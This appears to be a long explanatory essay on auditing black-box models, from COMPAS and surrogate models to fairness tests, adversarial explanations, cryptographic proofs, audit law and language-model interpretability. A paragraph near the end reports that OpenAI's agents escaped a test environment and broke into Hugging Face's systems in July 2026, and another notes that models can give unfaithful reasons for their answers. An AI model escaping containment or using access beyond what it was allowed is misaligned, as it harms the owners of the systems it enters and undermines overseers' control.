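In this table, *p* is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes the first factor 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. Even if *v* and *t* had been equal across the two groups, the false-positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap in error rates therefore doesn't establish that COMPAS would score two otherwise similar people differently because of race. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since they may reflect discrimination.

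Some other questions could be answered by comparing scores with outcomes, without explaining the model. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked a random pair of defendants correctly 63.6% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe's own study describes as satisfactory. A county could use that figure in deciding whether to keep the product, even without knowing the formula. ProPublica also found that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who reads the label the same way for both will overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women that might have corrected this, but Broward County did not use it.

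ProPublica then tried to isolate the effect of race by fitting a surrogate model, in this case a regression, to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The other inputs were age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. In this model, a Black defendant's odds of a higher score were 1.6 times those of a comparable white defendant. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no earlier or later offences, the chance of a higher score was about 18% if he was white and 26% if he was Black. This matches ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

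### One model for the scores and one for the outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit for people who have scores and outcomes but can't query the model. The auditor trains two interpretable models on the same people and features. One is a mimic model that predicts the scores, as a surrogate for the black box, and the other is an outcome model that predicts what actually happened. If a feature affects the two models' predictions differently, the black box may be giving it more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

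Both are additive models, which means that each feature makes its own contribution to the prediction:

prediction = *h*₀ + *h*₁(*x*₁) + *h*₂(*x*₂) + …

Some versions add terms for pairs of features. An auditor can plot each *h* as a curve and compare the models by subtracting the outcome model's curve from the mimic model's. Suppose the mimic model adds 0.1 to the risk of a 19-year-old and the outcome model adds 0.6. The difference of −0.5 suggests that the score understates the risk at that age. Tan and colleagues also compute a confidence interval for each difference, to avoid mistaking noise for a fault.

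The first tests of the method used scores whose workings were partly known. One was a published rule for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object and one each for signs of criminal activity and a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights from 126,457 stops scored by the rule and gave every other feature a weight of zero. Another was the Chicago police's score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released data with 16 features and said that the score used only eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. An outsider could use the same technique to check an owner's account of what goes into a score.

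On COMPAS, the number of earlier offences had a similar effect on risk in both models, but the effect of race differed. The mimic model assigned Black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes supported. It also assigned too much risk to women, in line with ProPublica's count, and low risk to 18- and 19-year-olds, who had the highest risk in the outcome model. Nobody had to pick these features in advance, which Tan and colleagues consider the method's main advantage over audits that start from one or two protected characteristics.

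But the mimic model imitated COMPAS badly. Its typical error was about 2 points on the ten-point scale, enough to confuse a 4 (low risk) with a 6 (medium risk). More flexible models did no better, and training on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The error more likely arose because COMPAS used information missing from ProPublica's records.

Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing information. If the black box uses a feature that the auditor lacks, and that feature also helps to predict the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should both make large errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13, while for three other scores it was close to zero. The test could still miss a feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, because its absence would make only the mimic model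 less accurate, and the errors need not be correlated.

The paper offers several possible reasons for the differences it found, including small numbers of people in some groups, missing features and a deliberately simple formula. Only 3% of the defendants were aged 18 to 20, for example, and only 19% were women. Choosing between these reasons would take further tests, which the auditors could not run on COMPAS.

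### A critic reconstructs part of the score

Rudin, Wang and Coker argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that missing information undermines both ProPublica's regression and the mimic model. COMPAS draws on up to 137 variables. If some of the unrecorded answers vary with age, a surrogate model will attribute their effect to age, and its age curve will be wrong even if the model predicts the scores fairly well.

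Rudin and colleagues worked around part of this problem by starting from Northpointe's documentation, which describes the raw score behind the ten-point scale as a weighted sum. Age and age at first arrest lower the sum, and everything else can only raise it. At any given age, the lowest possible score should therefore belong to someone with no criminal history and the least risky answer to every question, and that score depends only on age. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the age term, whatever the missing answers are.

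According to the documentation, the lower edge should have been straight, but it was curved. In Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction, each extra year lowers the general score by 0.056 up to age 33 and by only 0.021 after 50. They report that nobody had noticed this, despite the many papers on COMPAS.

This finding affects ProPublica's conclusion about race because ProPublica's regression sorted people into three broad age bands. It treated a 27-year-old and a 40-year-old as the same age, although the reconstructed curve puts their scores about 0.6 apart. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the regression could have attributed an effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from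 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

A gap in error rates between groups is weak evidence of which inputs a model uses. Among defendants in Broward County, a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, and for nobody else, has a false-positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The rule doesn't use race, but the Black defendants tended to be younger.

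The reconstruction has its own gaps. The researchers had none of the questionnaire items on work, education or substance abuse, so they had to assume that, at most ages, some people had given the least risky answers to those items. Criminal history, which they could measure, also predicted the remainder poorly. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

Rudin objects to using surrogates as stand-ins for a black box, but she built a partial one to examine a secret model. She and her co-authors use the result to argue for transparent models. It also supports the debugging argument, because the outside explanation exposed an apparent error in the owner's description of its product that a comparison of outcomes would have missed.

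Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal records and the lowest possible score for violence. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges. If the documentation is right about which factors lower a score, such a score suggests someone entered the data wrongly or left something out, but the researchers couldn't check. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, discovered a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down, but he couldn't show that it had changed his score. If he had been able to query the model, he could have resubmitted the form with the mistake corrected.

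### What an average can hide

Queries would also have settled much of the dispute over age. An auditor could submit one defendant's questionnaire at every age from 18 to 70 and plot the 53 scores. A partial dependence plot extends this idea to a whole group. To find its value at age 30, the auditor sets everyone's age to 30, leaves their other details alone, queries the model and averages the outputs. For *n* people the value at age *v* is

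PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, other details of person *i*),

where *f* is the black box. Repeating the calculation at other ages produces a curve.

*Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) describes several ways such a curve can mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. For example, opposite effects can cancel out. In the paper's simulated job market, the chance of an interview rises with age for one gender and falls with age for the other. Suppose a model gives men a 30% chance at age 30 and a 50% chance at age 50, and does the reverse for women. If half the applicants are women, the plot shows 40% at both ages, and the model appears to ignore age. Drawing a separate curve for each person or each gender would reveal the pattern, but the auditor would have to think of doing so.

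A plot also can't show the effect of a feature that the model never receives. One of the simulated models used only work experience, which in this job market depends partly on gender, so there is no gender input to plot. Resubmitting an application with a different gender would not change the model's output either. An auditor could find the difference in interview rates between men and women by comparing them, which requires only recorded outputs.

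That comparison is also limited because it covers only people who applied. In the simulation, 63% of job seekers in one gender group applied but only 23% in the other. Auditors who have data only on applicants could miss unfairness at the earlier stage, whether or not they use a plot.

Tan and colleagues propose a different way to look for indirect discrimination. They give the mimic model race and sex, even if the black box doesn't receive them, to see whether the black box's scores vary with either. Rudin's objection applies here too, because race in the mimic model may be a proxy for some legitimate feature that the auditor lacks.

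Hansen and Loftus end by questioning whether auditors should use any explanation method that relies on inputs and outputs alone. Their examples don't support quite so broad a conclusion, because they cover only partial dependence plots and two close variants. Hansen and Loftus leave LIME and SHAP to future work. A suspicious bend in a plot can still give an auditor something to test, but a flat plot is a poor reason to approve a model.

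### Testing decisions directly

If counting outcomes and changing inputs give firmer results than plots and surrogates, an auditor with query access might do better without explanations. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) develops a fairness test that uses no explanations. In its example, an auditor must decide whether a bank's approval rates for two groups differ by more than a permitted amount, δ.

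The auditor submits cases one at a time. After each answer, she compares how well two hypotheses fit the results so far: that the gap is at most the permitted limit δ, and that it is larger. She stops when one fits sufficiently better than the other or when she runs out of queries. When the gap was close to δ, the test often ended without a verdict.

A rough calculation shows why. With approval rates near 50% and *n* people in each group, the standard error of the measured gap is about √(0.5/*n*). Suppose δ is 10 percentage points and the measured gap must exceed it by two standard errors. A gap of 30 points then requires about 50 people in each group, while a gap of 12 points requires about 5,000. The test can require even more cases if the standard concerns only people who deserved approval, because fewer records are usable. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions reduced the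 number of queries for some standards, but helped little near the limit. An explanation would not remove this uncertainty, because the auditor is trying to measure the gap, not find its cause.

An auditor who doesn't know beforehand which groups to compare may still be able to try them all. A model with 25 yes-or-no inputs has 2,300 sets of three inputs, and each set can take eight combinations of values, which makes 18,400 small groups to examine. A script can do this if the auditor can send enough queries. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a difference between the outputs of two queries is a real difference in the model's behavior, so a long search doesn't produce false alarms by chance. A search through real-world outcomes would, because some small groups will have unusual results by luck.

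Direct testing is therefore a serious alternative to explanation for a model with a short table of inputs. Someone still has to decide what the script should look for, and a recent experiment tested whether a language model could do this.

### A language model as the auditor

In a November 2026 preprint, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang planted faults in models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries. Each model takes 25 facts recorded when a patient joined the trial, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Liu and Yang trained a logistic regression, an additive model, a set of decision trees and a neural network, once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency. They then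 made three faulty copies of each of these eight clean models, giving 32 models in total.

The models calculate risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A third of the planted faults were of each kind:

- A subgroup of patients, such as women who had lost half their field of vision, received a prediction that was too low by 1 unit of log-odds.
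- An established risk factor had its effect reversed. If drowsiness had raised the log-odds by 0.8, the fault subtracted 1.6, so that drowsiness now lowered them by 0.8.
- The prediction jumped up or down by 1 unit at an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

A drop of 1 unit lowers a predicted risk of death from 21.5%, the average among later patients in the trial, to about 9%. That error is dangerous for the patients affected. But if they make up 8% of all patients and would otherwise have had the average risk, the mean prediction for the whole group falls by only about one percentage point.

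The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It audited each of the 32 models three times, using only a calculator tool that returned predictions for patients the auditor made up. The prompt was the same for clean and faulty models of the same type. It did not mention planted faults, but it listed exactly three kinds of problem to look for: subgroups with the wrong risk, effects in the wrong direction and abrupt steps.

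GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models, or 96%. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so it found 23 of the 24 faults (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%) and missed only the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang had written for the purpose found all 24. The script searched subgroups defined by up to three conditions, checked the direction of each established risk factor and looked for the largest steps. Liu and Yang knew what kinds of fault to expect and gave the script a list of risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge.

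GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had chosen a check in advance. For most reports, it required an average effect of at least 0.25 units in the stated direction. They expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 60% of the 1,089 checkable reports did. After seeing the results, they defined three classes of failure and sorted the failed reports into them.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
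|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present on average, but too small | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true of at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

So most of the failed reports described something real. Many came from the decision trees and additive models, whose predictions move in small steps by design. The 79 reports in the third row illustrate Hansen and Loftus's warning about averages, because the check for steps relied on partial dependence, which averages over patients and can hide a jump that affects only some of them.

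In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted fault was first on the list of problems. An auditor who knew that a model was faulty would therefore find the long lists easy to use. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of them the first problem listed was not found in the model. The auditor would have to check each report with further queries before taking it to the owner. Liu and Yang recommend having a program do these checks, so that a person sees only the reports that pass.

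Each run also produced a surrogate model. On average, the surrogates explained 97.6% of the variation in the audited models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a surrogate fitted by an analyst. But they had a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. An auditor could use such a long surrogate to make predictions but could hardly understand it by reading it. Short rule lists are limited by the same trade-off between accuracy and readability. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks raised the share of variation explained for those networks only from 94.7% to 95.1%. Liu and Yang did not give it the weights of any faulty model, so they can't say whether white-box access would have helped it find faults.

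A faithful account of a model can also repeat the model's mistakes about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. An auditor can query a model to confirm that it contains a relationship, but needs patient data to learn whether the relationship is true.

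The experiment gives good evidence that an outsider can find large faults of familiar kinds with queries alone. It gives less support to the claim that explanations are necessary, because the script did equally well. The faults were artificial and strong, and all came from one dataset. The prompt also named the three kinds of fault, so the results don't show what GPT-6 Astra would find without being told what to look for. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a general auditor would have to show it can do that.

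### Pictures without a list of features

An auditor can work through 25 inputs with a script because someone has already named them. In a photograph, the only inputs are pixels. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 50,176 of them, which form more than 1.2 billion pairs, and hardly any pair means anything on its own. The properties that matter, such as surgical ink or skin texture, aren't separate inputs, and nobody can list them all. Text is difficult for the same reason, since a change of tone or topic involves many words at once. Direct tests still work, but the auditor needs a way to choose which ones to run.

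*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used generated pictures to audit five classifiers that judge whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. Two, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps that anyone could download at the time. A third was an early version of ModelDerm, an academic classifier that later gained approval for use in Europe. The other two, DeepDerm and a retrained version of a competition entry, were research models.

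For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to alter a photograph until the classifier changed its answer. The results are called counterfactual images because they show what would have had to be different. According to *More than skin deep* (2024), an account by the University of Washington's Allen School, which was involved in the work, the generator produced realistic changes in pigmentation, texture and other features. In each pair of pictures, the classifier judged one benign and the other malignant. Dermatologists then said which picture looked more like melanoma and noted how the two differed.

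The generator searched for changes that affected the output, so nobody had to suspect a particular feature first. The dermatologists described those changes in words and could judge whether they were medically relevant to melanoma. If a classifier's answer changes with something a dermatologist considers irrelevant, the auditor has a lead that would have been hard to get from a list of suspected features.

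Like the loan application resubmitted online, each pair also proves that the output can change. But the generator may have changed several things at once. If the second picture has darker pigment and rougher skin, an auditor would have to vary them separately to find out which mattered. The pictures must also resemble real photographs, or the classifier's outputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a clinic. A later paper, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated pictures of the retina from real ones.

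The dermatology audit came from outside the companies that made the apps, but it doesn't show that queries alone would have been enough. Training a generator together with a classifier normally requires the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each pixel, and computing them requires a copy of the model. A phone app may contain a copy, but an online service that only returns a score for each photograph does not provide one. An auditor of such a service could still submit pairs of pictures and compare their scores, but would need another source for the pictures.

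## Explanations when owner and auditor have opposed interests

An outside auditor can't compute the altered pictures or relevance maps without a copy of the model, but the owner of an online classifier could easily produce them, so the auditor might ask the owner for them. However, if a fault could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a withdrawn product, the owner has reason to prefer explanations that don't reveal it. The fourth premise of the debugging argument is that explanations expose hidden faults even when the owner has this incentive.

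*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial contexts for explanations. In a cooperative context, the provider and the recipient of an explanation both want the best possible system. The paper counts debugging and scientific research as cooperative, and to a degree medical diagnosis, since a company that builds a skin-cancer tool will work closely with the doctors who use it. In an adversarial context, the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan gains from giving an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal.

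Audits can be cooperative or adversarial. A bank's internal risk team usually wants to find a fault before a regulator does, but the regulator and the bank may well be opponents. A clinic and its software vendor both want correct diagnoses but may disagree about who is to blame for a wrong one.

### Many explanations for one decision

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Each explanation method summarises some property of the model, and several properties are equally reasonable choices. The provider can therefore choose among many defensible explanations, and the recipient has no correct one to compare them with. At best, the recipient can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions.

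A provider can have many explanations to choose from. One experiment applied four methods to a model's prediction of whether a particular American adult earned more than $50,000. SHAP put heavy weight on age, while DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse a prediction, gave the most weight to capital gains. In another test, on German credit records with 20 features, each person had more than 100 different sets of changes that would have reversed the decision. A bank could truthfully offer any of these as its explanation, and it would be unlikely to pick one that suggested discrimination.

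The owner's choice of model also affects the explanations. On diabetes patients' records, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. On the German credit records, fewer than half of the changes that reversed one model's decision also reversed the decision of another model with similar accuracy.

The recipient of an explanation may not notice that it comes from a useless model. Bordt and colleagues trained two classifiers on measurements of breast tumours, one with the correct diagnoses and the other with random ones. The first was right 96% of the time and the second 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

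All this can happen without any intent to deceive, but owners can also manipulate explanations on purpose.

### Two correct accounts of one refusal

SHAP is based on Shapley attributions, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score. The method starts with the reference applicant's values and replaces them with the real applicant's, one feature at a time. It records how much each replacement changes the score, then averages each feature's changes over all possible orders of replacement.

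For a score *f* with two features, an applicant (*x*₁, *x*₂) and a reference applicant (*r*₁, *r*₂), the attribution to the first feature is

½[*f*(*x*₁, *r*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂)] + ½[*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *x*₂)].

Suppose a bank computes 2 × income − debt and refuses anyone who scores below 5. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 scores 4, so the bank refuses her. The table divides her shortfall, the number of points her score is below the reference.

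| Reference | Reference score | Shortfall | Due to income | Due to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 5, debt 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Income 3, debt 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average over both | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The reference applicant in the first row has the same debt as the real one, so income accounts for the whole difference. In the second row the incomes are equal, so debt accounts for all of it. Both are correct Shapley attributions of a formula that anyone can read. An income of 3.5 or a debt of 1 would have got the applicant the loan, so the bank could truthfully tell her either that she earns too little or that she owes too much.

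SHAP usually averages over a set of reference people, as in the third row, so the attribution depends on who is in the set. Bordt and colleagues give an example with two groups, such as men and women. When they compared a person with everyone instead of only her own group, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other. They see no clear criteria for choosing the reference set in problems such as credit lending.

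A feature always gets an attribution of zero if the applicant and everyone in the reference set have the same value for it. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore has to choose the reference set herself and include people from outside the applicant's group.

### Checking explanations from the outside

Bordt and colleagues think that an auditor must be able to query the model even to check consistency, and that an auditor who can do so would do better to test the decisions directly. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied what an auditor can do without queries, given only a random sample of cases, each with its decision and the owner's explanation.

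Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a simple rule plus the region in which it should hold. A company might explain a rejection by saying that it rejects applicants with no degree and less than two years' experience. The auditor can look for other applicants who fit the rule and count how many the company accepted. If the region covers a share *λ* of all applicants, *n* cases include about *nλ* of them. If *λ* is 0.001, a thousand cases include only one on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/*λ*.

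The regions can become tiny when a model has many features. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect a similar problem with real images, but think some rule-based explanations can still be checked for tables with few columns. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP.

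The proof assumes that cases arrive at random. An auditor who can make up applicants could place many of them inside the region, but they might not resemble real applicants. A consistent explanation is also not necessarily informative, as the two accounts of the loan refusal show.

Honest explanations can save an auditor work. *XAudit* (2022), a mathematical study of auditing with explanations, reports experiments in which every type of explanation it considered substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. In the worst case, the savings varied greatly between methods. The study leaves incorrect explanations to future work, so these savings may not hold when the owner has something to hide.

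### Explanations that the auditor computes

The argument from ambiguity is much weaker if the auditor computes the explanations herself on the deployed model. She chooses the method, the settings and the reference set, so the owner can't pick the most flattering result. The methods may still disagree, but this does less harm because she can test each explanation with further queries.

Bordt and colleagues nearly agree with this. They accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and insist only that the examiner, not the owner, design and run them. They also say that their criticism does not apply to cooperative uses such as debugging.

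The owner still has some influence, because it chose the model and the explanations depend on that choice. An interpretable model would probably reduce this influence. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to interpretable models, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had examined such models in an adversarial setting.

The fourth premise is therefore defensible only in a narrower form. Explanations can give an auditor leads even when the owner is unwilling to cooperate, if the auditor computes the explanations and tests them on the model in use. The auditor has to check any explanation that comes from the owner, and one that shows no fault is very weak evidence that the model has none.

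### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

A court or equality body may also receive explanations as evidence. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) examine whether the methods' results can meet the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They conclude that the methods are often useful but cannot guarantee the insights they generate, so they should not be the only means of ensuring fair outcomes in high-stakes decisions.

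The legal definitions help explain why. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. If an attribution gives sex no weight in the refusal of a woman's application, the model may ignore sex, or the reference set may have contained only women. A weight above zero isn't conclusive either, because some versions of SHAP give weight to a feature the model ignores if it correlates with one the model uses. Resubmitting the application with only the sex changed would give better evidence.

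Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. An attribution that identifies part-time work as the reason for one refusal doesn't show how many women and men the bank refuses on that ground, or whether its rule is justified. Only a comparison of outcomes can establish the disadvantage. The attribution might still lead a claimant to make that comparison, which can matter in court because, under the EU's equality directives, facts that suggest discrimination shift the burden of proof to the defendant.

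### Is the audited model the deployed one?

An auditor who ignores the owner's explanations still depends on the owner to connect her to the right model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that an owner who keeps a model secret could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change the model after the audit. As a simple precaution, the auditor could submit some applications as an ordinary customer and compare the answers with those she receives as an auditor. This could reveal a difference in the cases she tried, but could not rule one out in others.

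Yadav and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee built from two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short string that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but it prevents the bank from substituting different ones later. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a computation on secret data was correct without seeing the data.

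In this system, the bank first commits to its model. It then sends each applicant a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. LIME depends on randomly altered copies of the input, so the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number to the choice of copies. Otherwise, the bank could keep drawing new copies until it got an explanation it liked. The applicant's computer doesn't have to refit LIME's linear model, because the proof shows that the bank's solution is within a small margin of the best possible one.

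Creating a proof for a neural network and standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units each, far fewer units than an image classifier has. A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that LIME explains the model well. The bank could still have trained the model to yield harmless-looking explanations, and Yadav and colleagues say that ruling this out would require a proof of training.

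*ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Without revealing the model or the data, the owner proves that the model results from running the stated training procedure on a dataset the owner has committed to. The proof would expose a departure from the procedure, but not a spurious feature or a history of discrimination in the dataset, since a model can learn either through training that follows the procedure.

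### Making the owner do most of the work

Other proofs concern a model's overall behaviour and need no explanations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor with few resources can check an owner's claim about a rate, such as a classifier's error rate. This saves the most when each evaluation is expensive, for example because a dermatologist has to judge every photograph.

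In the simplest version, the auditor chooses a random set of cases and the owner reports the result for each. The auditor checks that the reported results add up to the claimed rate, then re-evaluates a few of the cases herself. Detecting an error of size *g* takes on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations by the owner but only about 1/*g* by the auditor.

If the auditor wants to detect an error of 2 percentage points, the owner has to evaluate about 2,500 cases, depending on how much certainty she wants. To shift the rate by 2 points, the owner would have to misreport at least 2% of those cases. If the auditor rechecks 150 of them at random, she has a 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false report.

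With data from real people, the auditor must still collect on the order of 1/*g*² fresh cases, even though she evaluates few of them. Couteau and colleagues prove that no such protocol can avoid this in general. A program that generates artificial cases removes most of that work, but the result then applies to the artificial population, which may represent small groups badly. The method also assumes that the owner doesn't change the model once the audit begins. A commitment like the one in Yadav's system might help enforce this.

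Many common standards can be expressed as rates of this kind, including accuracy, several definitions of fairness and the frequency of harmful outputs. But proofs serve a different purpose from explanations in an adversarial audit, because someone has to specify the rate first. The protocol would not lead a clinic to consider surgical ink if the clinic had not already thought of it.

### How much access is enough

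In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one of these resources can replace another. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

In one task, the auditing network estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions from small classifiers with five inputs. For larger auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal activations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, since the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

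Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In this task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer changed but still looked plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditing networks on how well they separated false responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Also showing them the classifier's raw score raised the auditing score by 0.08 on average. Adding the classifier's last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer raised it by another 0.05.

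The average with full access is therefore roughly 0.69, which is far from reliable. The auditing networks had also learned from about 1,050 classifiers with known examples of cheating, which a real auditor would not have. Still, the two tasks suggest that queries can be enough to measure a gap if the owner answers honestly, and that an auditor needs deeper access mainly to check whether the answers are honest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that checking an owner's explanations will require a third party with more access to the model.

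### What the law lets auditors see

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission its strongest inspection powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate such a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks. It may request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. They don't extend to a bank's loan score or a clinic's skin classifier, which are built for a single purpose.

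Article 37 of the Digital Services Act of October 2022 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Under Article 40, these companies must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems if a regulator asks. The explanation comes from the owner, so Bordt's objection applies, but the regulator can compare it with the data.

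American rules are narrower. New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, enacted in December 2021 and enforced since July 2023, doesn't entitle the auditor to a model's weights. Goyal and colleagues cite California's SB 1119, a law on companion chatbots and children's safety, as part of a trend towards mandatory audits and related assessments. The governor approved it on 10 September 2026. California's SB 53, approved on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, which it defines narrowly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

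In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53's reporting duty did not apply, so the outside investigation published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, depended on terms agreed with OpenAI. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions settled in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

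## Language models: does looking inside add to asking?

The systems that METR's investigators examined were language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anyone who can query such a model can ask it why it gave an answer, which a clinic can't do with a skin classifier. Asking takes one query and returns plain English, so it is an easy alternative to post-hoc explanation. But the reply is just another output of the model, and it may not match the computation that produced the first answer. Turpin and co-workers showed in 2023 that a model can give fluent reasons for an answer that depended on something else.

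A language model's fault may also be harder to trigger. A skin classifier that relies on ink does so whenever ink is in the picture, but a language model may have a tendency that appears only in certain conversations, such as favouring one country when a user asks about foreign policy. A few well-chosen questions would confirm this, but the auditor has to think of them. To support the third premise of the debugging argument, an explanation method must therefore expose faults that ordinary tests and direct questions would miss. The fourth premise is also harder to satisfy, because most methods for explaining language models need the weights, which many commercial developers keep secret.

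### Ways of looking inside

Gradient attribution applies sensitivity analysis, the older method in the Atari study, to the words of a prompt. If a model recommends buying a car, and the gradient is large for the car's age and zero for its colour, the recommendation probably depends on the age. Relevance patching refines this method with propagation rules like those of LRP.

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation, which is a long list of numbers, into features that a person can read separately. It approximates the activation *h* as

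*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *d* is a direction learned from many activations and each *f* is the strength of that feature. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. For example, the activation (3, 3, 1) might be 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1). If the first direction is usually active in text about Russia and the second in medical text, an auditor would read the activation as "Russia, strongly; medicine, weakly". The labels usually come from a language model that has looked at the passages where each feature is most active, so they can be wrong.

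Other methods turn activations into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation *h* into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version, *ĥ*, close to the original. The usual score is

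1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

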